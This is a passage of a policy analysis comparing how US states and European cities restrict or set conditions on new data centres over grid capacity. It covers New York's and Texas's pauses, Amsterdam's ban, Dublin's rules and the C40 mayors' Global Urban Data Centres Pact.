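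Deciding what should follow a stop was the slow part in Europe. Amsterdam took 17 months to go from its first moratorium to lasting rules, and 19 months to go from its 2023 freeze to the current ban. Dublin's freeze lasted four years. New York and Texas have not reached this stage, so it is too early to call the American approach faster.

Texas and New York both have some dates to work towards. ERCOT told regulators in August that its checks would take several months but less than nine, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. New York's Department of Public Service must publish proposals on connecting large users by February 12, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Hochul also plans legislation on tax incentives and grid costs for the January to June session. The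 restrictions could still last longer than intended, as the Irish regulator's freeze did.

### Stopping projects or setting conditions

In both the US and Europe, some governments block data centre projects and others allow them with conditions. Restrictions in New York, Texas, Monterey Park and Amsterdam block the projects they cover, and Denmark's ranking currently has the same effect on most data centres. Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Dublin allow projects with conditions.

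Texas has the mildest restrictions of the places that stop projects. Its utility commission allowed ERCOT to keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury, so developers can make some progress before they are allowed to draw power. The pause is meant to protect the grid, but it could also make the grid harder to plan. Officials warned that it could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast and reliability assessment, Utility Dive reported.

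More importantly, the restrictions differ in what has to happen before building can resume. New York is waiting for a study and Texas for an audit, and officials can finish both without adding any power lines. Large data centres in Denmark are waiting for a bigger grid or new ways to use the existing one. Amsterdam has also linked any reconsideration to a grid expansion planned for 2035. American developers may therefore get an answer sooner, but the grid could still be as short of capacity as it is now.

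The US states' conditions for data centres give more weight to household bills and neighbours' consent, while Dublin's are mostly about having enough electricity. Pennsylvania's come closest to Dublin's because its agreement also requires new capacity for a site's peak demand, but developers there can refuse to sign.

Elsewhere in Europe, governments mostly set conditions or have no special rules. Cullen International, a regulatory research company, compared 19 countries, 13 of them European, and found that most had no national rules specifically for data centres. France, Germany and Spain are among the countries that regulate data centres' energy supply. Some governments also offer faster planning routes, which the UK opened to large data centres in January 2026, according to Slaughter and May.

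### Whether Amsterdam is typical

Amsterdam's ban is unusual even among Europe's main data centre cities. *The battle for megawatts* (2026), an opinion piece by an AI investor, notes that Frankfurt uses zoning to control where companies build. Cullen International listed Amsterdam, and Ireland until recently, as European examples of places that had stopped or restricted new development.

Milan has taken nearly the opposite approach. A 2025 decree maps where data centres may and may not be built, and cuts developers' contributions by 20% if they build on previously used land. A regional law of June 2026 adds faster approval for projects that meet strict green requirements. C40's *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact*, a website from a climate network of nearly 100 cities, describes both measures, as well as a scheme in west London that will use waste heat from data centres to warm more than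 8,000 homes.

Opposition is much more widespread than bans. The News International reported that a group called the European Data Center Monitor counted more than 70 projects blocked or curtailed between January and April 2026, apparently about as many as in all of 2025. In late November, Euronews' *Europe's data centre boom faces growing backlash from local communities* (2026) described protests from Ireland to Finland over energy, pollution and the effect on neighbourhoods.

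It is unclear how many of those 70 projects a local authority refused. The total includes projects that developers had to scale back, and The News International reports that resistance is moving from councils to courts, regulators and parliaments. In County Mayo, Ireland, for example, a data centre lost its planning permission in September after planners had approved it. The 70 projects are good evidence that building in Europe has become harder, but weak evidence that other cities are copying Amsterdam.

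City bans may also leave the largest AI projects unaffected. Only one of nine proposed European data centres of a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more is near a major city, Paris, according to DC Byte figures reported by Euronext. The others are spread from rural Spain to northern Sweden. Amsterdam can keep data centres off land it wants for housing, but companies planning gigawatt sites were already looking elsewhere.

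### The mayors' pact

Mayors launched the Global Urban Data Centres Pact at London Climate Action Week on June 23, 2026. A Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2026) gives the number of cities as 40, but C40's *Mayors from around the world unite* (2026) lists 41 founding signatories. A later list of 42 includes Quezon City in the Philippines.

Seventeen of the founders are American, including Phoenix, Chicago, Boston and Austin. The eight European founders are Athens, Barcelona, Bologna, Copenhagen, Heidelberg, London, Milan and Oslo. Amsterdam, Dublin, Frankfurt and Paris did not sign, so London is the only one of Europe's five largest data centre markets to have joined.

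The mayors described their aim as "not to reject data centres" but to make sure that expansion brings cleaner energy, lower costs and healthier communities. Their standards are nonetheless strict. The text, C40's *The Global Urban Data Centres Pact* (2026), calls for data centres that:

- reuse old buildings or previously developed land and displace nobody
- use no fossil fuels on site, even for backup power
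- secure enough new renewable generation or storage to match their demand and consumption
- avoid drinking water and put their waste heat to use
- pay for the grid and water infrastructure they need
- publish data on their environmental and health effects

The 60 MW project in Dublin would fail this test if it met the Irish rules with a gas plant, and so would almost any data centre with diesel generators. The pact goes further on backup power than any of the nine measures in the table. Massachusetts comes closest, by saying developers should look for alternatives to diesel.

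The pact is not binding, which made it easier for the mayors to agree on such high standards. They commit to "putting forward this vision" and call on the industry to help carry it out. The text contains no deadlines or penalties and does not oblige a city to refuse a project that falls short. Many mayors could not promise much more, because regulators, utilities and national or state governments control most of the grid and electricity prices.

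The pact also leaves cities free to take any of the approaches used in America, including stopping construction. At the pact's launch, Seattle's mayor, Katie Wilson, said she was eager to sign a one-year moratorium that the city council had passed unanimously. Boise, another founder, adopted its moratorium in November. Phoenix instead requires developers to get a special permit from the city council to build outside industrial areas, and to keep noise to 45 decibels or less at night.

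### The case for each approach

The best argument for the American approach is that a data centre is easier to stop before anyone has promised it power. Existing contracts in Ireland and exempt projects in Amsterdam leave room for years of growth despite the restrictions. New York halted permits while most of its planned data centres were still only requests for power. If the state writes good rules during the halt, they will apply to far more of the industry than rules written after five years of construction. Residents can also vote out a governor who makes the wrong decision, but not an energy regulator.

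The European approach has the advantage of directly addressing the shortage of grid capacity. Denmark holds back data centres so that hospitals, factories and heating plants can use the capacity available. New York's halt applies statewide, so it would stop the 60 MW project even beside a substation with ample spare capacity. Lower thresholds in Amsterdam and Dublin also make it harder to avoid the rules by building several smaller sites.

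*The battle for megawatts*, by an investor in AI infrastructure, rejects restrictions in both the US and Europe and calls for governments to expand power supply and the grid instead. The investor has money at stake, but he and the Danish critics of the priority law are right that restrictions add no capacity. Governments can build more and still need rules until the new lines are ready.

American states could borrow Dublin's new practice of assessing the grid at each proposed site. New York could then exempt projects from its halt where the grid has room. States could also copy Amsterdam's reporting rule. According to C40, data centres there must keep a public register for at least five years, with quarterly figures for electricity, solar output, waste heat and water-use efficiency. A town considering a developer's proposal could then check how the company's existing sites perform. Pennsylvania's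 first such reports are not due until July 2027.

Europe could learn from how Texas got developers to answer its questions. Some data centres had ignored an earlier state survey on power and water use, according to Greenberg Traurig. After the governor threatened to deny grid connections, 93% of projects in the community impact review replied. In the EU, only 36% of data centres had met their reporting duty by June. Texas had more leverage, because its developers still needed a connection, while most of the European sites already had one. But European grid operators could require a complete report before they let a site expand.

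Amsterdam could also follow Massachusetts and publish its conditions for accepting new data centres once the grid has grown. Developers would then have several years to arrange clean electricity and plan how to supply their waste heat to nearby homes.
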